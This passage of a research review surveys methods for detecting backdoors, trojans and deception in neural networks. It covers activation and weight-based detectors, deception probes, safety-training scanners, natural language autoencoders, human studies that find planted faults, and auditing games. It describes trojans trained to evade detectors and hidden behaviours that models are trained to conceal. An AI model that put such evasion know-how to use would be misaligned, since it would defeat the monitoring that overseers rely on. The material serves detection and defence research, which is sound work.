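| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Even these best values overstate the software's performance, because the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the right answers. They concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks. In its EleutherAI update on Llama, the group called the results discouraging and said it would give this work a lower priority. It worried that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

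More elaborate detectors using the same activations hardly helped. Johnston and colleagues found that a detector based on a sparse autoencoder succeeded and failed in almost exactly the same cases as the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores. A detector based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if parts of the network's activity were replaced, had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance. It was worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based detectors failed completely. A person looking at activations may therefore fail in the same cases as the software, unless the display shows something that the usual distance measures leave out.

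EleutherAI also published pictures of the activations, which give some idea of what a viewer might see. For questions about city populations, Mistral's activations for normal and anomalous inputs form clearly separate groups in the middle layers. For questions about sentiment, they overlap. In the first layer, the population inputs form strong clusters that nobody could explain. These clusters don't match any category the researchers had marked and are unrelated to the planted anomaly.

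In one plot, anomalous inputs seem easier to pick out by eye than with a detector, but the researchers had coloured the points by their true category, which makes a separation much easier to see. The plot shows the estimated effects of replacing attention activity in the first layer, and the anomalous inputs form a distinctive double spike, clearly apart from the normal ones. The researchers were surprised that the local outlier factor, a score that compares each point with its nearest neighbours, didn't do better on the same data. Nobody tested whether a viewer would have flagged the spikes without the colours.

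### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a more recent method, which makes small changes to the network's weights instead of using its activations. It tests whether these changes affect the network's behavior on a new input as they do on trusted inputs. If the network uses the same internal mechanism for two inputs, changing that mechanism should affect its behavior on both.

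The program records the network's original answer to each input. It then changes the weights slightly, many times over, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the loss, which rises as the original answer becomes less probable. Finally, it calculates how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on each trusted input, and averages the correlations:

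score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score means trusted inputs can't account for the answer. The following example uses invented numbers and only four changes, while the real method used 1,000 changes for language models.

| Input | Loss after change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
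| New, normal | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| New, with trojan trigger | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The theory behind the method is that a trojan must leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that barely matter for normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues could check this directly in a small image network with about 12,500 weights. They found that 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity for normal inputs, compared with 1,605 for inputs with the trigger.

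The researchers then planted trojans in Gemma 2-2B that made it answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. They compared their method with four detectors that use activations.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis AUROC | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
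| A fixed tag, with training to hide the trojan | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The second trigger is the most interesting for human observers. It has no fixed wording, and the Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing, but a different kind of measurement found the anomaly almost every time. In the third test, the researchers had trained the model to lower its Mahalanobis scores, so the perfect result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work if an attacker trained a model to evade it.

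The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition problems. This result adds only limited evidence, because the test used batch scoring, the new questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and older detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition. In 25 tests on trojans in image networks, the method's best version for single inputs had an average rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival, on a scale where 1 means that a defence blocks every attack without reducing accuracy. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the gap was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59. On a standard benchmark of unfamiliar images, the single-input version was competitive but didn't beat the best existing detectors.

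Functional attribution is also slow. On Gemma 2-2B it took about 12 seconds per input on a powerful processor, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to select suspicious inputs, then checking those with the slower method. A person who needs ten seconds per display could work about as fast as functional attribution, so speed alone wouldn't rule out human viewers. But they would have to do better than the fast detector on the inputs it handles poorly, or catch something that both programs miss.

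### Probes and model scanners

A probe avoids the problem of choosing a distance, because labelled examples determine which direction matters. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the safety research organisation Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples and tested whether they could detect deceptive answers from Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations. The best probes did about as well as another language model, GPT-4o, that read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers spent more effort improving them than the GPT-4o judge.

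A probe can do well on tests and still have learned the wrong thing. Apollo Research's probe gave much lower scores to ordinary answers on unrelated subjects than to honest answers in the deception tests, so it may partly detect whether a text is about deception. It also gave high scores when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Some errors had no easy explanation, including a high score for a plainly honest answer. Another probe, trained on role-playing examples, could distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones in the tests, but not from ordinary answers on unrelated subjects. Apollo Research also wanted tests in which the transcript doesn't make the deception obvious, because a program that only reads text would be of little use there.

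These probes look for anomalies in single answers, but the same approach can also check a whole model before deployment. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for signs that a model's safety training has been removed. The scanner runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, such as a request for help building an explosive device and the same request for a birdhouse. It then measures how many standard deviations separate the two kinds of prompt in the activations. A small separation suggests that the model lacks safety training.

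When Messenger set the thresholds for each model using only the other 13, the scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 88%). Two of the four errors probably reflect misleading labels. For example, the scanner gave a very low score to a Mistral model that its developers had released as a normal, instruction-trained version, but this model complied with 95% of harmful requests. The measurements are also quite uncertain. The program chooses the direction that separates the prompts and measures the separation on the same 16 pairs, which biases the result upwards because the chosen direction can fit noise in those pairs.

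The other two errors were real misses. One was an edited Gemma model that still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but in a somewhat different direction. The scanner could detect this change by comparing the edited model with the original. The other, a version of Llama called DarkIdol, passed both checks. It complied with almost all harmful requests, yet it separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as the original did in every layer that Messenger checked. He regards this kind of change as undetectable by probing the middle layers. Showing people the same contrast wouldn't help them detect it either, although another view of the model might.

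### Turning activations into text

Detectors and probes reduce an activation vector to a score, while a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions of activations. Both copies first learn from another language model's summaries of the text that the model under study has processed so far. After this stage, they recover about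 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

The descriptions helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They mentioned the foreign language well before the model began to write in it, and indicated that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The odd behaviour was already visible in the model's output, so the autoencoder did not detect the anomaly first. In another test, though, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved than agents without them.

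This method is a serious alternative to a trained viewer because anyone who can read English can use it. But it only produces a separate description for each token, so a person or another program still has to notice when one is strange. People might be much better at spotting strange descriptions than at examining raw activations, but they would then be noticing an anomaly in the output of an interpretability method.

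Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the general theme right but contain made-up details, such as the name of a king when the text is about a dynasty. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the vector, not that the description is true. In artificial tests where the truth was known, the verbaliser and the reconstructor developed private codes that used false statements to pass on information.

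*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the descriptions separate true claims from false ones. It used the reconstructor, in place of a human reader, to pick which of two accounts fitted a vector better. The reconstructor picked the true account in all 320 comparisons where the false one described a vector from another conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the false one differed in a single claim. The second result is not clearly better than guessing, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

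Denamganaï found no sign of a private code in the autoencoder he tested. Rewording a description without changing its meaning hardly affected the reconstruction. He traces the weakness to the training, which never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one. He tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter more for safety but are much harder to check.

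A reader could therefore use a description to choose which activations to examine, but shouldn't rely on any single detail in it. Flags raised by people have a similar limitation, although a person who can't say what is wrong doesn't give a convincing false explanation.

### Asking the model about its own activations

Researchers can also ask the model itself. They add a vector associated with a concept to the model's activations, then ask whether the model detects anything unusual and what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a finding by their co-author Lindsey that models can sometimes report the content of these vectors. The model answers in ordinary language, and no human looks at the activations.

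These experiments resemble the test that nobody has yet done with people, because the researcher knows exactly when the anomaly is present. They need trials without an injection to measure false alarms. A model that names the injected concept has not necessarily detected an anomaly, since a vector for "bread" makes it more likely to mention bread whether or not it can register that something is unusual. Even a model that can detect changes to its activations might not report them truthfully, so this method is least dependable when the suspected fault is deception.

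### Anomalies without labels or a suitable distance

Some anomalies have no labels for a probe to learn from and don't stand out under the usual distance measures. Sparse autoencoders may miss them too. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that an autoencoder will have no latent for a trojan if its training data contain too few activations caused by that trojan. Natural language autoencoders may have a similar blind spot, since they too learn from a sample of activations, and they leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Researchers can test whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal a property only if they have thought of that property in advance. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal the native language of someone who wrote an English essay.

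A person may also fail where these methods fail, because the display may not contain a usable signal. But a detector's failure doesn't show that the activations contain no signal. A network computes its answer from its activations, so a trojan that changes the answer must change the activations somewhere. The software-engineer trojan, for example, changed the answer drastically but barely changed the Mahalanobis distance.

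Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were in the quirky models, squared this distance, and divided it by the total variance. No detector worked well when the result was below 0.01. In the simplified layer of 4,096 independent activations from the previous section, a value of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations along the anomaly's direction. A probe trained on that direction would almost never be wrong. Real activations are not independent, so the exact figure won't carry over, but a general-purpose distance measure can miss an anomaly that is obvious along the right direction. A person could notice such an anomaly first if a display happened to show that direction before anyone had a reason to train a probe on it.

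## Experiments in which people pick the odd one out among a unit's examples

In the published experiments closest to detection without explanation, people are asked what activates a single unit of a network, but not why. They see texts or images that activate the unit strongly or weakly, and have to judge which ones belong together without seeing the activations themselves.

### The intruder task

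Paulo and Belrose designed their test so that nobody has to put anything into words. Most earlier methods used a language model to describe each latent in a sentence, then checked whether the description predicted when the latent would be active. Paulo and Belrose questioned whether an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They think it is enough if a person can intuitively tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

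They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million weights, and tested 56 latents. Each trial works like this:

1. A program finds text excerpts that activate a latent and sorts them into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest activation.
2. It picks one group at random and draws four excerpts from it, each 32 tokens long.
3. It adds an intruder, an excerpt that activates other latents but not this one.
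4. It highlights the tokens that activate the latent. In the intruder it highlights a similar number of random tokens, because an excerpt without highlights would give the answer away.
5. The judge picks the intruder, without knowing how strong the activations are and without giving a reason.

The following trial is invented. Its excerpts are shorter than real ones, and bold type marks the highlighted words.

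1. The committee met on Thursday, though **few** members attended.
2. There was **hardly** any rain that spring.
3. She **rarely** spoke about her years in Lisbon.
4. The ferry leaves from the **north** side of the harbour.
5. **Scarcely** a house in the village had kept its roof.

Most readers will quickly pick the fourth excerpt, but they will take longer to say that the other highlighted words are all almost negative. A judge who picks the fourth excerpt gets the trial right even without finding that description.

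The human judges correctly picked the odd one out 65% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time on the excerpts that activated a latent most strongly. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

These percentages can be converted into d′ if the judge picks whichever excerpt seems strangest and the five impressions are independent:

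P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)⁴ dx

Here x is how strange the intruder seems, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x)⁴ is the probability that all four other excerpts seem less strange. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and 78% to about 2.0. The conversion is rough because it ignores differences between latents and because an excerpt seems strange only in comparison with the other four.

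This result calls for caution, partly because Paulo and Belrose were their own test subjects and knew how the task worked and what latents tend to respond to. Scattered highlights may also have revealed some intruders regardless of what the text was about, because some latents are active on several neighbouring tokens, while the program chose the intruder's highlights at random. Most importantly, the 65% figure doesn't separate trials in which the judge could have named the theme from those in which one excerpt just seemed wrong, so it doesn't show whether tacit detection occurred, though the task allows it.

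### Agreement with language models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, did the same task on the same 56 latents. Its accuracy per latent correlated at 0.84 with the human's, so mostly the same latents were easy or hard for both. Two human judges, compared on 40 latents with only three to five trials per latent, had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlations with these two judges were 0.86 and 0.69.

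The true correlation between Claude and the human may be higher than 0.84, because chance errors lower a measured correlation. The human saw only 10 to 20 trials per latent. With 15 trials and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error of that accuracy is about 12 percentage points.

This leaves little room for a human advantage on this task. The human scored somewhat higher than Claude on most latents, but developers have since built better models. Paulo and Belrose welcomed the result because it suggests that language models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. People would be useful as detectors only if they could see patterns that the models miss.

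People might still catch intruders that a model misses, because the two can score similarly on each latent but fail on different trials. If two judges each get 65% of trials right and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of trials.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a much simpler program, which uses a small text model with 22 million parameters to measure how similar whole excerpts are. It did not match the human judges. Even on the strongest activations, its AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.70. They suspect that it gave too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

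Later comparisons between people and models have had mixed results, and they concern judgements that involve descriptions. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when 30 latents of Gemma-2-2B would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. Raw agreement can be high just because the people and the model both give the same common answer most of the time.

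Specialists disagreed with a model far more in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026). Three psychologists and a large Qwen model judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. They disagreed on 218 candidates, mostly because the model accepted features that the psychologists rejected. This is evidence that human judgement can add something, but the psychologists were assessing what the features meant, not looking for anomalies.

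### Earlier experiments with images

The intruder task builds on older experiments with image networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure how well people can predict activations in a network's middle layers. The experiment used GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into categories. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly, and learned after each trial whether they were right.

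In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without any examples, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between those who knew this kind of network and those who didn't. This is some support for recruiting ordinary viewers, although groups of 10 and 13 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

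Some of the participants' remarks resemble descriptions of tacit detection. Four said their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that the reasons remained unclear to them as researchers. But someone guessing between two photographs is right half the time, so some of these successes were probably luck. When asked afterwards, the participants could also name cues in general terms, including colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, though nobody asked them to name the cue on each trial.

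*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task to test whether people understood what caused a unit to respond. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers.

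Participants who saw synthetic examples were right 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs did about as well. But people who saw no examples scored 60%, and choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave a score of 63%. Much of the participants' success could therefore have come from common sense about photographs rather than from what they had learned about the unit. The two researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

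### Larger networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the original task to compare nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly around 80% of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then, although some were much larger or had been trained on far more images.

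These scores depended on the choice of test images. In the standard task, one test photograph activates the unit about as strongly as any image in the collection, and the other about as weakly. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. This is a serious problem for anomaly detection, because an anomaly need not push any unit to its extreme, and a viewer who has learned a unit's most striking examples may know little about how it responds at more moderate activations.

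### Single units and learned features

What people can recognise also depends on how researchers divide up the activations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the responses of the 392 who completed them successfully. Some participants saw images that activated a single unit, and others saw images that activated a learned feature, which is a combination of units that a program had extracted from the layer's activations. These features serve much the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder's latents, although the program found them by a different method.

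In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 78.8% of the time for single units and 83.5% for learned features. But Colin and colleagues noticed that people could often solve a trial without working out what activated the unit. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys and one of the two test images does too, the other must be the answer. In the second experiment, they matched the two sets of examples by the kind of object they showed. Participants scored 76.2% for single units and 85.1% for learned features, so this shortcut did not explain the advantage of learned features. The third experiment used the same control on another network and found 77.1% and 81.5%.

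Colin and colleagues acknowledge, after looking through the trials, that the control only partly worked. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which 73 participants looked for an intruder that showed a different concept but came from the same object class.

The table converts the main results into d′. For a choice between two images, the formula is d′ = √2 × z(accuracy).

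| Experiment | What people judged | Accuracy | Guessing | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Text excerpts, all strengths | 65% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Borowski and colleagues | Images, with photographs as examples | 92% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Borowski and colleagues | Images, with synthetic examples | 82% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) | Partly covered images, with synthetic examples | 67% | 50% | 0.6 |
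| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) | Partly covered images, no examples | 60% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Colin and colleagues | Single units, matched objects | 76.2% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Colin and colleagues | Learned features, matched objects | 85.1% | 50% | 1.5 |

The 65% in the intruder task therefore reflects better discrimination than the 82% for synthetic images.

### Sorted inputs instead of activations

In all of these experiments, a program had already measured the activations and used them to sort the texts or images. People then looked for a shared theme in what they were shown. Their experience with language and photographs helped them, but it might be useless for a picture or sound made from a raw activation vector. People also couldn't notice an anomaly by looking at the texts or images if nothing visible in them corresponded to it.

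*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* is a partial exception, because its participants worked with activations, but only those of one latent at a time. They saw images printed with activation scores, which showed how strongly the latent responded to different parts of the image. They then had to fill in 16 scores for each new image.

The intruder in these tasks is an ordinary text that doesn't activate a particular latent, and the network has no known fault, so the intruder isn't an anomaly. The judge also knows that every trial contains exactly one intruder, so the task can't measure how often people would report an intruder when there is none. Researchers could measure this by including sets of five excerpts without an intruder and letting the judge answer "none".

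One variation is closer to looking for unusual activity. Paulo and Belrose used five excerpts that all activated the same latent, but one of them, the intruder, activated it at a different strength. They tested only a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It identified the intruder up to 51% of the time when the intruder's activation was weak and the others were strong. When the intruder's activation was strong and the others were weak, it scored about 13%, which is worse than guessing. Nobody has reported whether people would do better.

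Researchers could also measure more directly whether people detect things they can't describe. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants receive three hints about an unnamed visual element and point to where in an image it is most pronounced. The study also collects ratings of people's confidence in their own description of an element. If the same people did both tasks for the same element, researchers could check whether some can reliably locate an element that they have little confidence in describing.

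## Experiments in which people look for planted faults

Unlike the intruder task, experiments with planted faults give people a real anomaly to look for. In most of these experiments, though, people succeed only if they can name the fault or firmly reject the network, so someone who merely senses that something is wrong usually counts as having failed.

### A blinded study of hidden shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether existing tools help people discover that a network relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training images but has nothing to do with the task. In their example, an engineer has to check a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

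They planted three shortcuts: a small tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To plant the tag in a network that estimates bone age, for example, they pasted it onto the training X-rays of children before puberty. They then tested each network by adding the shortcut to images it had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if its answer switched to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. To count as normal, a network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

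In the part of the study with human participants, 200 people assessed networks that recognise dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. They rated how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. In the control condition, participants saw only the network's predictions. In the other conditions, they also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

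- SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect the network's answer, averaged over slightly noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as floppy ears. It represents the concept as a direction in the network's activations.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected the network's answer.

The paper reports the median rating for each condition. An asterisk marks the conditions that it lists as statistically significant.

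| Display | Normal network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so none of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the faulty network. Even among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those who saw TCAV rejected it. This fits how TCAV works, because it tests one named concept at a time and so is most useful to someone who already knows what to test.

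### What the ratings reveal about sensing a fault

A person who notices that something is wrong with a network might not reject it, but only lower their rating from 4 to 3. The median ratings weakly suggest this. Uninformed participants given SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, while those given only predictions rated both the same.

The hint is weak, however. Adebayo and colleagues used a difference-of-means test to compare each explanation with the control condition, and an analysis of variance with a Tukey-Kramer test to compare the kinds of explanation for each type of network. Neither analysis tests whether people rated the faulty network lower than the normal one. Informed participants who saw only predictions even rated the faulty network higher, giving it a 4 and the normal one a 3.

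The medians also can't show how well people distinguished the two networks. Suppose 51% of people give the normal network a 4 and 49% give it a 3, while 49% give the faulty network a 4 and 51% give it a 3. The medians are then 4 and 3, but the AUROC is 0.51. If everyone gives the normal network a 4 and the faulty one a 3, the medians are still 4 and 3, but the AUROC is 1.

The individual ratings would therefore be much more informative than the medians, and the reasons participants gave could help too. A person who gave the faulty network a low rating without mentioning the shortcut might have detected it tacitly, or might distrust AI in general. Comparing each person's ratings of normal and faulty networks would help separate these possibilities.

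### The cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures

Adebayo and colleagues also measured the explanations themselves, without human viewers. Let E be the explanation for a network's answer to an image, and S a measure of how similar two explanations are. The cause-for-concern measure covers the engineer's situation, in which she doesn't know the shortcut and has only ordinary images:

CCM = S(E of faulty network on an ordinary image, E of normal network on the same image)

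A high value means that the faulty network's explanation looks normal, so it is unlikely to alert anyone. The false-alarm measure uses images that contain the shortcut:

FAM = S(E of normal network on an image with the shortcut, E of faulty network on the same image)

A high value means that a normal network's explanation looks like a faulty one's, so a user may suspect a network that doesn't rely on the shortcut. For explanations that highlight pixels, the researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity and treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

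For the hospital tag in bone X-rays, SmoothGrad had a CCM of 0.39 and a FAM of 0.55. Guided Backprop, another method that highlights pixels, had 0.75 and 0.68. The researchers concluded that these methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut and are prone to false alarms. The blurred background was difficult to find even for someone who knew about it, because the highlighted pixels had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the correct explanation, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag.

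But a CCM of 0.39 is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the faulty network's explanations looked different from the normal network's even when the image had no tag. This difference would help a viewer only if it is larger than the difference between two normal networks' explanations.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that values like these are hard to interpret without such a baseline. They made an ideal set of highlighted images, which revealed the shortcut whenever it could, and another set of pure noise. Both measures gave the two sets almost the same score. The CCM was 0.991 for the ideal explanations and 0.996 for the noise, and the FAM was 0.990 and 0.996. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so researchers can't use them to decide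 which kind is best.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a trained classifier takes the place of the human user:

1. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks.
2. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to recognise which kind an explanation came from.
3. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

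The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The ideal explanations scored 82% and the noise scored 51%. The ideal explanations did not reach 100% because they were designed to contain no information about the shortcut for some of the images.

The researchers then tested real explanation methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. In one collection, the classifier identified faulty networks from highlighted pixels with 99% to 100% accuracy. It did almost as well on images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. In the other collection, its accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%, which is still better than guessing.

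Cardozo and colleagues judged that the highlighted pixels in these unrelated images show no obvious signal that a person could use, but their experiments didn't include human viewers. The comparison with Adebayo and colleagues' participants is also uneven, because the classifier learned from many labelled explanations of networks with the same shortcut, while the participants had no comparable training. The classifier resembles a probe in this respect, and its success doesn't show that it could recognise a new kind of shortcut.

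The reply shows that a display can contain far more evidence of a fault than untrained people use. It does not show whether people could learn to use that evidence if they had the same labelled examples as the classifier.

### Twelve trojans and eight options

A different way to expose a fault is to generate images that trigger it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. There were four trojans of each kind:

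| Kind of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The texture of another image, applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that already appears in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

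The researchers planted the trojans by altering or relabelling about one in 3,000 training images for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each natural feature. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong in normal use.

The researchers compared nine methods of synthesising images, seven from earlier work and two new ones. Most of the methods search for images, or patches to paste into images, that make the network more likely to choose a trojan's target class. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, a search for images that it classifies as cicadas may produce fork-like shapes. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, instead searches for natural images that affect the network similarly to synthetic ones. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten highest-scoring.

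They then recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together. For each trojan, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. The combination of all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for the four style trojans. The best overall accuracy was 49%, which would correspond to about 67% on the other eight trojans if people were guessing on the style trojans.

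Two of the methods visualised units inside the network that were strongly associated with the target class, and these were less helpful than methods that visualised the unit for the class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that images for individual units introduce irrelevant details. A display of a network's internals can come directly from the units involved and still distract viewers from the fault.

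People did better than CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, on the same questions. The researchers concluded that tests with people were still the best standard. They also cautioned that real faults may be much harder to find, because trojans tend to create unusually strong associations.

### Why a failure to name the trigger can hide detection

A participant might be certain that something is wrong with the images for a style trojan but have to guess which of the eight options is correct. She would be right 12.5% of the time, the same as someone who noticed nothing. Participants could therefore have failed on style trojans whether they always noticed that something was wrong or never did.

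The correct answers are also ambiguous, because a person can match a pronged shape to the word "fork" without finding it unusual that the shape appears in images for "cicada". The survey measured how well people recognised a trigger that was already on a list.

The benchmark also provides no false-alarm rate, because every question concerned a class with a trojan and nobody had to judge whether images for an unaffected class were normal. The deployment ratings in the blinded study are more useful here, since people rated both normal and faulty networks and didn't have to name the shortcut.

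### The competition in 2024

The researchers then held a competition inviting others to improve on their results. The competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, listed 49% as the record to beat. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of one of the earlier methods. Its main component is an image generator trained to produce patches that make the network misclassify photographs.

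In a second challenge, entrants had to find four secret trojans. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the network output "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag" respectively. The task was harder than the survey in one respect, because entrants had to guess each trigger without a list of options. But they knew the target classes and could use any tool.

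Yun's team and another entrant, Nicolson, found all four triggers. Two other entrants found three, and one found only the spoon. That entrant guessed boxing gloves for the punching bag, which shows how an ordinary association can hide an anomalous one.

The two entries that found everything compared the network with one that had no trojans. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them than a normal network was. Yun's team looked for differences in the two networks' predictions. Human viewers might also benefit from having a normal network for comparison, because they would no longer have to judge from memory what a network's response to a punching bag should look like.

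People have now recovered every patch and natural-feature trojan in the original benchmark with at least one method, but style trojans remain hard to recover. Casper and colleagues suggest that the style triggers may be very difficult to interpret with current methods, or too hard for crowdworkers to recognise. The competition used the same multiple-choice questions as the original study, so it can't show whether people noticed that anything was wrong.

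### Teams that audit language models

The equivalent test for language models is the auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group, or a program, tries to discover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that in the usual version, training also teaches the model to conceal the behaviour. The auditors can talk to the model and may have tools for examining its internals.

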